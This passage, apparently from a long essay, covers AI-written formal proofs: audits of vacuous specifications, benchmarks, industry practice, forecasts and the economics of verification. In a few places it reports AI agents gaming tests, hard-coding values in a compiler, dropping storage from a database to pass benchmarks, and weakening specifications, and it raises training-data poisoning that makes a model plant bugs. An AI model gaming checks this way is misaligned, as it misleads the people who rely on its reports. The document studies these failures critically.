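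Google has the models and computers to keep the proofs current. It also has a reason to care, since Google Messages uses the same protocol, though the proof covers only Signal's implementation. But Google Messages competes with Signal, and Google could lose interest in Signal's code at any time. A foundation has no competing product and can hire reviewers who work for neither company. However, it depends on donors, and its staff would learn about planned changes later than Signal's engineers would.

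The best arrangement is probably for Signal to keep the specification next to the code and have outside cryptographers approve any change that weakens a theorem. A foundation could pay those reviewers. The proofs can come from whoever produces them most cheaply, even a rival AI company.

The processor model is just as useful to anyone else who verifies Arm programs, so Signal has no particular reason to own it. It could be kept in CSLib, a shared Lean library meant as a foundation for verification projects. Slides from Lean FRO (2026) list Kohli and Chaudhuri on CSLib's steering committee, alongside de Moura and researchers from Amazon and two universities.

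## An audit of AI-written proofs: accepted by the checker but saying little

Experts reviewed every specification for the Signal proofs. Developers of other AI systems often report only how many programs the verifier accepted, even when a language model wrote the specification as well as the program and the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dafny accepted 99.1% of one system's programs on a set of exercises, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs came with any guarantee about their results.

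### A sorting routine that need not sort

Suppose a company wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and a model writes this specification:

```
b := sort(a)
guarantee:  b has the same length as a
```

A correct sorting routine meets this specification, and so does a routine that returns the list unchanged. The full specification is longer:

```
b := sort(a)
guarantees:  1. b has the same length as a
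             2. no number in b is smaller than the one before it
             3. every number occurs in b exactly as often as in a
```

If only the first two guarantees were required, a program could answer [3, 1, 2] with [0, 0, 0]. If only the second were required, it could always return an empty list, an example from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The third guarantee rules out both programs and makes the first unnecessary. Without the words "exactly as often", a program could still turn [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2].

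Even the full version may not be what the company wanted. If the company sorts orders by date, it may need orders from the same day to stay in their original sequence.

### Did the verifier accept it, and what did it prove?

Vempaty and colleagues asked three questions about each program: whether the verifier accepted it, whether the proof referred to the specification at all, and whether the specification expressed what the user wanted. They had one model, Claude Opus 4.7, attempt each problem ten times.

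To answer its first two questions, the audit rebuilt a 2025 prototype by Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula that writes programs in Dafny and translates them into Python. The audit then ran the rebuilt prototype on three sets of programming exercises.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
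| Of those, with any guarantee about the result | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Of those accepted, with a guarantee that refers to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 99.1% depends heavily on the prototype's prompt, which contains an example program with no guarantee about its result, followed by a list of test cases. Dafny assumes these test cases pass during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Opus copied this format, so for most programs Dafny proved little more than that they finish and don't make errors such as reading outside an array. Someone who hears that 99% of programs were "verified" would probably expect more. Anthropic and Theorem proved a similar property for the 123 libraries, but they stated it openly.

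The 1.9% figure can also be misleading. A guarantee counts only if it names a rule that the specification defines in a separate file. The full sorting specification would not count if the model wrote its three guarantees directly into the program, but a guarantee naming a rule that is always true would. The 5.3% figure is therefore a better upper limit on the share of HumanEval proofs that establish anything about the result.

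Most of the programs worked anyway. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the tests, but the proofs did not show that the programs were correct.

### Does the specification express the requirement?

For the third question, Vempaty and colleagues used their own system, VCG, which the company Emergence AI is developing. One VCG agent writes the specification, another writes the program, and a third writes the proof. An internal audit had found that about 27% of the components Dafny accepted didn't refer to their specification. VCG now rejects such components, so everything it labels as verified passes the second question.

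They tested VCG on two sets of Rust exercises. In the first, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.5%) failed hidden tests. In the second, 1,545 of 6,870 were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves, so the failures are only indirect evidence of bad specifications.

Vempaty and colleagues found stronger evidence when they checked the specifications of the 1,316 programs in the second set that were fully verified and had passed the hidden tests. They compared each specification's conditions on the input with a reference and ran its guarantees on correct and incorrect answers. Only 535 programs (40.7%) had a specification that passed every check.

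Emergence AI has an interest in a test that its own product always passes, but it also published less favorable results. Its blog post about the system, *VCG*, reports that on three Python tests, VCG's programs came with proofs but were correct 14 to 16 percentage points less often than programs Opus wrote directly. The company mainly blames specifications that drift from the requirements, though Opus may also have memorized some of the exercises.

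### How well models write specifications

Models often fail to write a correct specification for a problem they can solve. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 programming problems. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of them but a correct specification for only 57.2%, and the next best model specified 27.2% correctly. The models had one attempt and no tools.

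*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) let agents revise their specifications with feedback from Verus. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the 581 problems, and two other leading models on 51.1% and 57.8%. Of the 187 problems where GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and its ordinary code could also be checked, it had solved 153 in Python.

Specifications of whole system designs seem harder. In *TLA+-Bench* (2026), the strongest model wrote a correct TLA+ specification from an English description 16% of the time, or 26% when given the names the test required.

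Sometimes the specification is right but the proof fails. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports that 92% of the AI-written input conditions and guarantees preserved the intended behaviour, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. Such failures waste time, but they don't mislead anyone, because the verifier reports them.

All the models named here are older than the best ones of late 2026, which probably do better. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence about Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 restated 239 of the VeriContest specifications for a different verifier, and tests and reviews found none that it had weakened. But restating a formal specification is easier than writing one from an English description.

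Benchmark builders make mistakes too. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications to test whether models could write verified code for them. According to Amster and colleagues, its creators later read specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the original task.

### What an automatic check can catch

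Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, applied three checks to 7,081 programs with AI-written specifications that Verus had accepted.

| Check | Specifications flagged | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is a guarantee always true, or an input condition impossible to meet? | 104 (1.5%) | Only the specification |
| Does it accept correct cases and reject incorrect ones? | 1,672 (23.6%) | Cases with known answers |
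| Can Verus prove it equivalent to a reference specification? | 3,765 (53.2%) | A correct reference |

Only 42.3% passed all three. The last check probably flags too many programs, because a failed proof attempt doesn't show that two specifications differ. For over half of the flagged programs, a failed attempt was the only evidence. The reference can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36.

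The first check would miss the weak sorting specification, because some lists have different lengths and so "same length" is not always true. The second check would catch it if someone supplied [3, 1, 2] as a wrong answer for the input [3, 1, 2]. But this check works only if the supplied wrong answers include one that the specification accepts. Wang and colleagues also made 415 variants of good specifications by deliberately weakening their guarantees. Their test cases caught 334 of these variants and missed most of the rest.

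Contradictory assumptions need a different check, because anything follows from a contradiction. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict each other. The project added this check after a theorem with contradictory assumptions passed an AI review of its meaning.

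A person has to settle questions that the requirement leaves open, such as the order of records with the same date. People can also disagree about what a clear requirement implies. One VeriContest problem is about dividing tomato and cheese slices between two kinds of burger. Its specification allowed the answer "impossible" even when a solution existed, so a program that always gave that answer would have passed. Two experts disagreed at first about whether the specification needed correcting.

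### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to have different authors write the specification and the program, so that a bug in the program doesn't become part of the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. When the programs contained bugs, each of three models wrote correct specifications only about a quarter of the time, although syntax errors caused some of the failures. Assigning the two jobs to separate agents is not enough. VCG does this, but its agents run on the same model, and most of its specifications still failed a check. Using a person or a different model for one of the jobs might make shared mistakes less likely, but none of these studies tested that.

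There is better evidence for having people or models read a specification without being told what it should mean. In the method of Amster and colleagues, one model translates the specification into English without seeing the requirement, and a second compares the translation with the requirement. They scored the method by averaging the share of good specifications it accepted and the share of bad ones it rejected. It scored between 88% and 93%, compared with between 80% and 84% for a single model that saw both the specification and the requirement. When the translating model also saw the requirement, the method caught fewer bad specifications. A stronger judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored over 91% without the translation and gained little from it. The test used only short specifications.

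A model's opinion is still weaker evidence than a concrete wrong answer. Tests by Agarwal and colleagues showed that 191 specifications written by GPT-5.3 Codex were wrong, but the model approved 49 of them.

Another remedy is to break the program deliberately and check whether the specification rejects the wrong answers. For the sorting routine, an engineer might delete the step that swaps two numbers. If the specification accepts the unsorted list, it is too weak. Xie and colleagues generated an average of about 2,250 wrong answers per problem, partly from broken programs and partly by altering correct answers. Their tool found 60 faulty specifications after human reviewers had found 45, and later reviews brought the total to 132, or 13% of the benchmark. The method needs little human time once the tool exists, but someone must know which answers are wrong. The tool also couldn't run 15%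 of the specifications, so people had to review those.

Tools can also make sure that an AI system proves the statement people approved, as AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper does. Serbanuta and colleagues reject a proof if the theorem differs by even one character from the original. This takes no human time per proof, but it doesn't detect whether the original specification was bad.

Human review costs more than proof, at least for small programs. Experts took about seven minutes to review each VeriContest problem, with specifications that had a median length of 26 lines. At the $139,000 per person-year implied by the seL4 accounts, each review cost about $9. Proving all 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems with Opus 5.5 later cost $1,792, or less than $2 per problem. The reviewers had clear problem statements and knew Verus well, so seven minutes is probably too low an estimate for most commercial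 software. It was also too little time for them to find every mistake.

### Who vouches for the specification?

A buyer who can't judge a specification can't judge the proof either. A seller who promises only that the program is verified can use a weak specification, which is cheaper to write, easier to prove and hard for the buyer to recognise. A careful seller has to charge more for review, but the buyer can't tell what the extra money pays for and may choose the cheaper offer.

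Choosing tools by acceptance rate would make this problem worse. Wang and colleagues compared StarVerus with AutoVerus, a proof-writing system they had adapted to write specifications too, running both on GPT-4o. Verus accepted 77.0% of AutoVerus's programs and 73.4% of StarVerus's, so a buyer who chose by acceptance rate would have picked AutoVerus. But 12.6% of AutoVerus's specifications had guarantees that were always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

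Sharing specifications may solve the problem for common components. Many companies need the same ciphers and file formats, so they can split the cost of a careful review and reuse the result. A program written for one customer has no such group to review its specification. The customer knows best what the program should do but may not be able to read the specification.

Sellers could help by showing the customer examples instead of logic. A shop owner who has never heard of Dafny can see that [0, 0, 0] is the wrong way to sort [3, 1, 2], and can say whether sorting may swap two orders from the same day. The seller could supply a list of such cases, along with an English translation of the formal specification written by a model that hasn't seen the requirement. But a seller might leave out the awkward cases, so an independent reviewer should choose the cases and sign the result. A reviewer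 who also works for other buyers would have a reputation to lose.

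## Do AI companies verify the code their models write?

Anthropic and Google have used AI provers on other people's code, in the 123 libraries and in libsignal. They also have a lot of their own code, much of which their models write. If proofs were already worth the money for ordinary software, these companies should be among the first to use them, since they have the strongest models and can run them at cost.

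### How much code AI writes, and who checks it

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company warns that counting lines overstates the gain in productivity.

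Other well-known figures measure different things. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had written no code by hand for more than two months. That describes individual engineers, not whole companies. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote 90% of the code on many teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the company-wide average was then closer to 50% of merged lines. In February 2026, de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* put the share at Google and Microsoft at 25 to 30% of new code, which is almost certainly too low by now.

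At Anthropic, engineers direct and review the code Claude writes, and an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it is merged. The company tested the reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic also expects human review to slow AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

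This combination of people, tests and AI reviewers seems to be normal. Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* reports that companies selling coding agents usually use "verifying" code to mean that an agent runs tests or criticizes its own output, or that another model judges it.

### Proofs about their own software

Some large technology companies prove properties of selected components of their own software. Slides from Lean FRO describe the Google team behind zerocopy, a Rust library that lets programs read raw bytes as structured data without copying them. The library needs "unsafe" Rust, in which the compiler no longer guarantees memory safety. According to the slides, such code accounts for about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. Programmers usually write down the conditions that keep it safe only in comments, which no tool checks.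 With the team's tool, Anneal, they can write the conditions in Lean inside those comments and prove them. The team designed Anneal for AI agents, and in a demonstration, Google's coding tool Antigravity wrote unsafe Rust and proved it sound.

Microsoft is using AI and Lean to verify parts of SymCrypt, its cryptographic library, while experts remain responsible for the important specifications. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," Son Ho of the SymCrypt team says in slides. Amazon similarly reserves proofs mainly for security boundaries. Its coding product, Kiro, makes lighter use of formal tools, with a solver that analyses specifications and generates tests.

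None of these examples involves the software that trains AI models or confines AI agents during testing. By Amazon's criteria, the confining software would be a strong candidate for verification, because it can be small, its purpose is easy to state, and a failure could do serious harm. A company might keep such work confidential, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. There is also no sign that any of these companies requires a proof before merging ordinary code.

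### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

The best-known case of an AI company applying formal methods to its own product came from Cherny in September 2026. Cherny asked Opus 5.5 to formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building applications with Claude, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that appear only when events happen in an unexpected order.

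Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification agree that the bugs are real and call the result good news. They object to the conclusion some readers drew, that a prompt can now verify a program. Claude read the code and wrote its own model of it, and any theorem it proved was about the model. An invented example shows how the two can differ:

```
program:
    send the request
    if no reply arrives in time, send it again
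    record the reply

model:
    send the request
    record the reply
```

Claude could prove that a formal model of a program sends each request exactly once, even though the program itself sends a request twice if the reply is slow. A customer might then pay twice for the same order. The proof checker would still accept the proof, because it checks the proof only against the model, not the program.

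Tolmach and Klaus cite evidence that models write specifications that don't match the code. For a benchmark called SysMoBench, Claude was asked to write a TLA+ specification of how etcd keeps its servers in agreement. It returned roughly the one printed in the original research paper on the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Another model-written specification kept old votes, which the real program overwrites. Across leading models, the specifications scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code.

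This weakness matters much less for finding bugs. If a wrong model of the SDK leads Claude to report a bug that isn't there, an engineer can run the real program, see that the bug does not occur, and discard the report. But if Claude finds nothing wrong with a faulty model, the engineer has no reported bug to test. Tolmach and Klaus therefore recommend translating the code into the proof language with a fixed program instead of a language model, or at least comparing the model with the real code on generated inputs, as AWS does with Cedar.

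Someone also has to choose what to prove, and a short prompt leaves that choice to Claude. For a queue that several tasks share, Tolmach and Klaus list questions such as whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether memory can run out, and which operations other tasks can interrupt.

Cherny's result doesn't show how much the formal methods contributed, since Claude might have found some of the 16 problems if Cherny had just asked it to look for bugs. Category Labs provides some evidence that formalization helps. While verifying critical parts of the Monad blockchain, its engineers found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed at a high effort setting, as well as ways to make the software faster. But this is the company's account of its own work, and Anthropic has since replaced that model.

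### A compiler without a proof

Anthropic also had parallel agents write a 100,000-line C compiler, which took two weeks and cost less than $20,000. According to de Moura, the compiler can build Linux and several widely used databases, but nobody verified it, and the agents hard-coded values to satisfy the tests.

A compiler is a natural target for proof, since CompCert's developers have already shown how to specify what a correct one does. Price may be part of why nobody verified this one. The agents wrote it for at most $0.20 per line. At Opus 5.5's list prices, the tokens for the xv6 proof would have cost about $7 per line of kernel. At that rate, a proof for 100,000 lines would cost about $740,000, or 37 times as much as the compiler.

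This is a crude estimate, because the theorems would be different and a large compiler might need more or less proof per line than a kernel. But it suggests that AI may have reduced the cost of code faster than the cost of proofs. The seL4 team spent about five times as much effort on specifying and proving its kernel as on designing and writing it. If the ratio is now much higher, a manager who compares the price of a proof with the price of the code will find proof less attractive than before. It would be better to compare the price of a proof with the loss a bug would cause, which doesn't shrink when code gets cheaper. For an experimental compiler that nobody depends on, that loss is close to zero.

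De Moura wrote in February that AI could not yet prove the compiler correct. That may no longer be true, since Hickey's agents produced a verified compiler over the summer.

### Why Jane Street changed its mind

Jane Street, a trading firm, writes most of its software in OCaml, a language whose strict type system rejects certain mistakes, such as adding a date to a price, before the program runs. In *Formal methods and the future of programming* (2026), Yaron Minsky writes that for 25 years, anyone who asked was told that the firm had no interest in going further. "I'm not saying that anymore," Minsky writes, though Minsky doesn't think the firm was wrong before.

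Coding agents changed Jane Street's view of whether formal verification is worthwhile. The firm found that types became especially valuable when agents wrote the code, because types spare people some of the checking and give the agent precise feedback about its mistakes. It expects stronger proofs to help more in both ways. Jane Street also has deep control over the language it uses and programmers who are ready to adopt formal verification, advantages that few other companies share.

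The firm's motive is close to Kleppmann's second reason, that people cannot review everything AI writes. A bug in a trading program also costs the firm its own money, so it is more likely than most software companies to adopt verification early. In the post, the firm expresses interest in verification but does not report having verified any software.

### What happens when a model has to prove its fix

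*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) examines whether proofs help with everyday software maintenance. It starts from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. A model receives the report and the code, and its fix must pass tests it isn't shown.

For each issue, an automated pipeline wrote a formal specification of the changed code. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's bounds from too few points. The specification has two main parts:

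```
box := bounds(points)
guarantees:  1. every point lies inside the box
             2. each side of the box touches at least one point
```

Without the second guarantee, a program could avoid cutting anything off by returning an enormous box. The pipeline accepted a specification only if the correct fix met it and the old code did not. It also tested the specification against small deliberate errors in the fix, and AI auditors looked for wrong programs that would still pass. Proving everything the new code calls would have been too much work, so the pipeline used assumptions to describe the unchanged functions and tested those assumptions on random inputs.

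Ma and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the issues under different conditions. The results below are averages over four runs with Nagini, a verifier for Python. The last column uses Opus 5.5's list prices, with no discount for cached input.

| What the model received | What it had to submit | Issues solved | Input tokens per issue | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issue | A fix | 85% | 200,000 | $0.88 |
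| The issue | A fix with its own specification and proof | 84% | 438,000 | $1.92 |
| The issue and the place to change | A fix | 92% | 140,000 | $0.62 |
| The issue and a correct specification | A fix and a proof | 95% | 354,000 | $1.56 |

Asking the model to write its own specification and proof more than doubled the cost and solved no more issues. The extra cost was only about a dollar, which a company would gladly pay if it improved the results. With a correct specification, the model solved 95% of issues, but much of that gain came from learning where to make the change, since the model solved 92% when given only the location. The paper's main results, which use a single run, report 88% for the location alone and so attribute more of the gain to the specification.

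When Ma and colleagues asked the model only for a specification and a program that met it, the proof succeeded in at least 499 of 500 cases in every run. But across the three verifiers they used, AI auditors approved only 56% of the specifications. Rejected specifications usually described only some of the functions that mattered. In four attempts at each issue with Nagini, one of the verifiers, the model wrote an acceptable specification every time for 24% of the issues, sometimes for 49%, and never for 28%.

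Unlike the agents that tried to cheat in other projects, the model hardly ever weakened a specification it received, keeping at least 99.9% of the original clauses in each run. A company can therefore expect a useful proof if people supply the right specification.

Tests alone missed many differences between the model's fixes and the official ones. When auditors looked for inputs that exposed these differences, the share of issues solved without help fell from 85.0% to 58.2%. That drop is nearly a third of the fixes that had passed (26.8 points out of 85), though Ma and colleagues describe it as about a quarter. Some of the rejected fixes may be acceptable, since two programmers can handle an unusual input differently without either being wrong.

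The study also shares a weakness with Cherny's experiment. The proof covers a separate version of the changed code, and AI judges decide whether that version matches the fix that goes into the project. Opus 4.8 is no longer Anthropic's best model, and newer ones may write better specifications.

### When one specification serves many changes

For most of these issues, a proof would not have saved a reviewer any time. The median fix adds four lines. The Nagini specifications average about 29 lines, and at the rate experts reviewed the VeriContest specifications, reading one that long would take about eight minutes. Most engineers could read the fix faster. Replacing code review with specification review saves time only if people can approve a specification once and keep it while the code changes many times.

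lean-zip is a project of that kind. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert zlib, the compression library, from C into Lean with little guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests, and Claude then proved this theorem:

```
for all data smaller than 1 gigabyte and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

Claude chose the size limit because it made the proof easier, not because compression requires one. De Moura expects better tools to remove such limits.

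Lorica (2026) describes in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* how AI agents then repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, with Lean checking the proof after each change. If a change broke the proof, the agents had to fix the proof before the change was accepted. Nobody had to inspect each new version in detail. In a published benchmark with 212 MB of files to compress, a Rust version took 5.77 seconds and lean-zip only 4.57. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory.

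Lorica contrasts this with a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The changed database passed its tests. Requiring a proof that stored data can always be read back would have blocked the change.

However, the compression theorem would hold for a program whose compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged, and such a program would be very fast. To rule it out, the project needs the tests inherited from zlib, which check the file format, and benchmarks that measure output size. Users also have to trust Lean's compiler, because the theorem is about the Lean program and not the compiled code.

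Amazon's engineers described the same benefit when they optimized their authorization engine, but people proposed many of those improvements. With agents, a company can try hundreds of changes and keep the few that help. This makes the proof more valuable because the company reuses it for each attempt.

### De Moura's forecast

De Moura expects engineers to spend their time on specifications while AI writes the programs and proves them correct. Since proofs would cover every input, people would no longer need to review most of the code.

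Much of de Moura's argument is that code review fails to catch bugs. The Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, a library that protects internet connections, exposed private data and went undetected through two years of code review, when people wrote all the code. AI produces far more code, and people stop reading it carefully once they see that it usually works. Anthropic's worry about human review as a bottleneck supports this argument.

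De Moura argues that tests are not enough, because a capable system can pass any fixed set of them without solving the problem, as the hard-coded values in the C compiler show. An attacker who tampered with a model's training could even make it plant bugs designed to pass a known test suite. Proving the code correct against an independent specification would expose any of these bugs that violate the specification. De Moura also argues that the checker should not belong to the company that sells the model. Anthropic uses Claude to review code that Claude wrote, while Lean is a checker that anyone can run.

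To address the shortage of specifications, de Moura proposes using a slow, simple program as the specification, like ShardStore's reference models. A person and an AI system write it together, then the AI writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. This would suit sorting, compression or calculating a tax bill. It would help less when even the simplest version of a program is as complicated as the fast one.

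Companies that write software for new AI chips spend months testing it before they can deliver it. De Moura thinks those months could shrink to hours if an AI system could produce the program and its proof together. Verification would then pay for itself through earlier sales, even if it prevented no losses. De Moura created Lean, so he has an interest in this outcome, and so far lean-zip is better evidence for faster optimization than for faster delivery.

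### Keles's forecast

Alperen Keles expects companies to build their systems around verified components and to test the rest. In December 2025, Keles pointed out that most programs have no formal specification and many lack even an informal one. For such a program, the code is the only full description of what it should do, so there is no separate specification to prove it against.

By November 2026, Keles thought that AI had made formal verification mainstream, citing the number of start-ups and interest from the leaders of Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It does get mainstream attention, but companies don't yet check most of their code this way. Keles had also become more specific about where proofs work, comparing a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can precisely define the engine's simple purpose. Designers have guidelines for the seat and customers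 have wishes, but no formula can tell them whether it is right.

Keles also argues that the results of tests are easier to check than those of proofs. A failing test produces a bug report that an engineer can read and reproduce. A proof is a claim about every possible input, and one mistake in the definitions can undermine it. Keles would therefore like people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

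Some qualities of a program, such as its speed, are easier to measure than to prove. Nobody has a good mathematical model of how fast a program will run on a particular modern processor.

One of Keles's early arguments was that code written in proof assistants is slow, partly because these tools often represent numbers in a form that suits proofs but makes adding a million to a million take about a million steps. lean-zip has since shown that code written in a proof assistant can be fast, at least for compression. But, as Keles would expect, the agents still needed benchmarks to find out which versions were faster.

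AI also reduces the work required by alternatives to proof. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. If a company can remove so many errors without a specification, fewer remain for a proof to prevent.

### Where the forecasts differ

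De Moura lists cryptography, basic libraries, storage engines, parsers, network protocols and compilers as early targets. Keles would probably choose much the same list, since people can state how all of these should behave and that behaviour seldom changes. They disagree about the much larger amount of code that uses these components, such as billing systems, websites and internal tools.

SWE-Proof provides some evidence about that code. Ma and colleagues also ran their pipeline on 266 larger tasks from a configuration tool, a library website and a web browser. It produced specifications that passed every check for 242 of them (91%). Most of the other tasks only moved or renamed code, so there was no change in behaviour to specify. This suggests that engineers can state the purpose of more everyday changes than Keles's argument implies. But the pipeline was given the correct fix and the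 tests. A company would need the specification before anyone knew the correct fix, and Opus 4.8 failed at that task almost half the time.

If newer models, using only the original report, pass that audit on nearly every issue, de Moura's forecast becomes much more plausible. If they keep leaving out required behaviour, people will have to write or correct the specifications, and companies will do that only for components that change little.

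Company rules would be more direct evidence. A company might let agents merge a change without human review if it comes with a proof against an approved specification. Such a rule would support de Moura if it spread to billing systems and internal tools, and Keles if companies applied it only to ciphers, parsers and storage engines. Anthropic and its competitors could show how far the practice extends by publishing the share of merged code that such specifications cover, next to the share that AI writes.

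Anthropic could also repeat its test of the automated reviewer, this time with specifications. Engineers who had not heard about the past incidents on claude.ai would specify the components involved, and others would count how many of the bugs those specifications excluded. De Moura's forecast implies that the specifications would exclude most of the bugs. Keles would expect many of the bugs to be in behaviour that nobody had thought to specify.

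## Who pays when software fails: blockchains, liability law and public funding

De Moura and Keles disagree mainly about how much code people can specify. But a company that can specify a program may still decide not to verify it, if failures would cost the company less than the work. A payer who decides on financial grounds should follow this rule:

```
verify if  s × p × L > C
```

L is the total loss from a failure to everyone it hurts. p is how much verification lowers the probability of that failure during the component's life, compared with the cheaper checks the payer would otherwise use. s is the share of the loss that the payer bears. C is the cost of all five jobs over the same period, from choosing the target to maintaining the proof.

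### One component at three prices

Suppose a company sells a product with a 5,000-line component that will stay in use for ten years. A failure would cost $50 million in total, and verification would lower its probability from 3% to 1%. So p is 0.02, and p × L is $1 million.

The table shows C in three situations. A proof by hand takes 0.3 person-days per line, which is the seL4 rate excluding work on general tools, and a person-year costs $139,000, as implied by the seL4 accounts. A proof with AI costs $35,000 in tokens, at the xv6 project's estimate of $7 per line, and takes about five weeks of an engineer's time. The other figures are assumptions.

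| Job | All by hand | AI writes the proof | AI also repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Writing the specification | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Proving | $950,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Checking the specification | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Maintaining the proof for ten years | $400,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Total (C) | $1,460,000 | $560,000 | $260,000 |

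In the middle column, AI cuts the cost of proving by 95%, but C falls by only 62%. Maintenance now makes up most of C, and cutting the cost of proving to zero would save only another $50,000. If AI also repairs the proof after each change, C falls to $260,000. People still have to decide what the component should do and whether that has changed.

Whether these prices are low enough depends on s.

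| Share of the loss the payer bears (s) | Loss avoided (s × p × L) | All by hand | AI writes the proof | AI also repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000,000 | Don't verify | Verify | Verify |
| 30% | $300,000 | Don't verify | Don't verify | Verify |
| 5% | $50,000 | Don't verify | Don't verify | Don't verify |

A company that bears 5% of the loss would not verify the component even if proofs were free, because the other jobs would still cost at least $210,000. At the lowest price in the table, the failure would have to cost $260 million in total before verification paid off for that company.

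AI can change p as well as C. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, in which a script found 500 high-severity vulnerabilities by asking a model to look for exploits. If attackers can do the same, unverified code will fail more often. Doubling p in the example would make verification worthwhile for the company at s = 30% even without AI repairs. But its engineers can also use such models to find and fix bugs, which lowers p again without any formal proof.

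### Blockchains, where bugs cost money at once

Programs on a blockchain hold and transfer money directly. A thief who finds a bug can take the money within minutes, and no bank can reverse the payment. L is therefore large and easy to estimate, which should make blockchains one of the best markets for verification.

Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, has published one of the few before-and-after estimates of what a blockchain proof costs. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before they work out the results, so they have to accept each transaction based on the sender's balance from a few blocks earlier. The sender may have spent the money since, so Monad reserves 10 units of its currency in each account for fees. The theorem is that the sender of every accepted transaction can pay its fee. If a sender can't, the whole chain stops. A similar failure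 halted another blockchain, Sui, in May 2026.

The proof about the design took four person-weeks by hand in July 2025. Category Labs estimates that AI agents could now do more than 95% of it, which would cut the time to less than a week. At the seL4 rate, that would reduce the cost from about $12,600 to less than $3,200. Either amount is tiny compared with the cost of a halted blockchain, so cost was never a good reason to skip this proof. The work also caught a mistake before anyone had written the code. The first design checked only the sender's balance, but a transaction from one person could trigger a program that emptied someone else's account.

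Cheaper proofs matter more for how much of its software Category Labs can verify. The company started with the riskiest parts and now aims to verify the entire program that executes transactions, but much of that work remains. The proof about fees assumes seven facts about how transactions run, and the half of the mechanism written in Rust is unverified. The engineers simplified the code for an earlier proof about running transactions in parallel, and the company is still adapting that proof to the current version.

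The proof about the design also missed a bug in the real code that crashed one computer on a test network. The engineers later proved that the C++ function behaves like the design. They learned to ask agents for a counterexample before asking for a proof, because an agent may spend days trying to prove a false statement but find a counterexample at once when asked.

Even with this much at stake, Category Labs also uses cheaper methods. For Monad's staking code, it compared the program with a simple model on generated inputs, then planted bugs to see whether the comparison would catch them. The tests initially missed one because they never created enough validators, the participants who confirm transactions. Such methods reduce p for any later proofs because they catch some of the same bugs for less money.

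### What blockchain projects pay

Aave, a lending service whose token holders vote on its spending, publishes what it pays for security. Its main supplier of proofs is Certora, a company that verifies blockchain programs.

| Proposal | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Certora, one year from September 2023 | $1.5 million | Proofs, code review, review of governance proposals |
| Certora, one year, proposed in October 2025 | $2.39 million | 4.5 full-time staff for Aave's new version: proofs, code review, fuzz tests, monitoring |
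| Launch of the new version, approved in October 2025 | up to $1.5 million | At least nine code reviews, proofs, tests, a public bug-finding contest |

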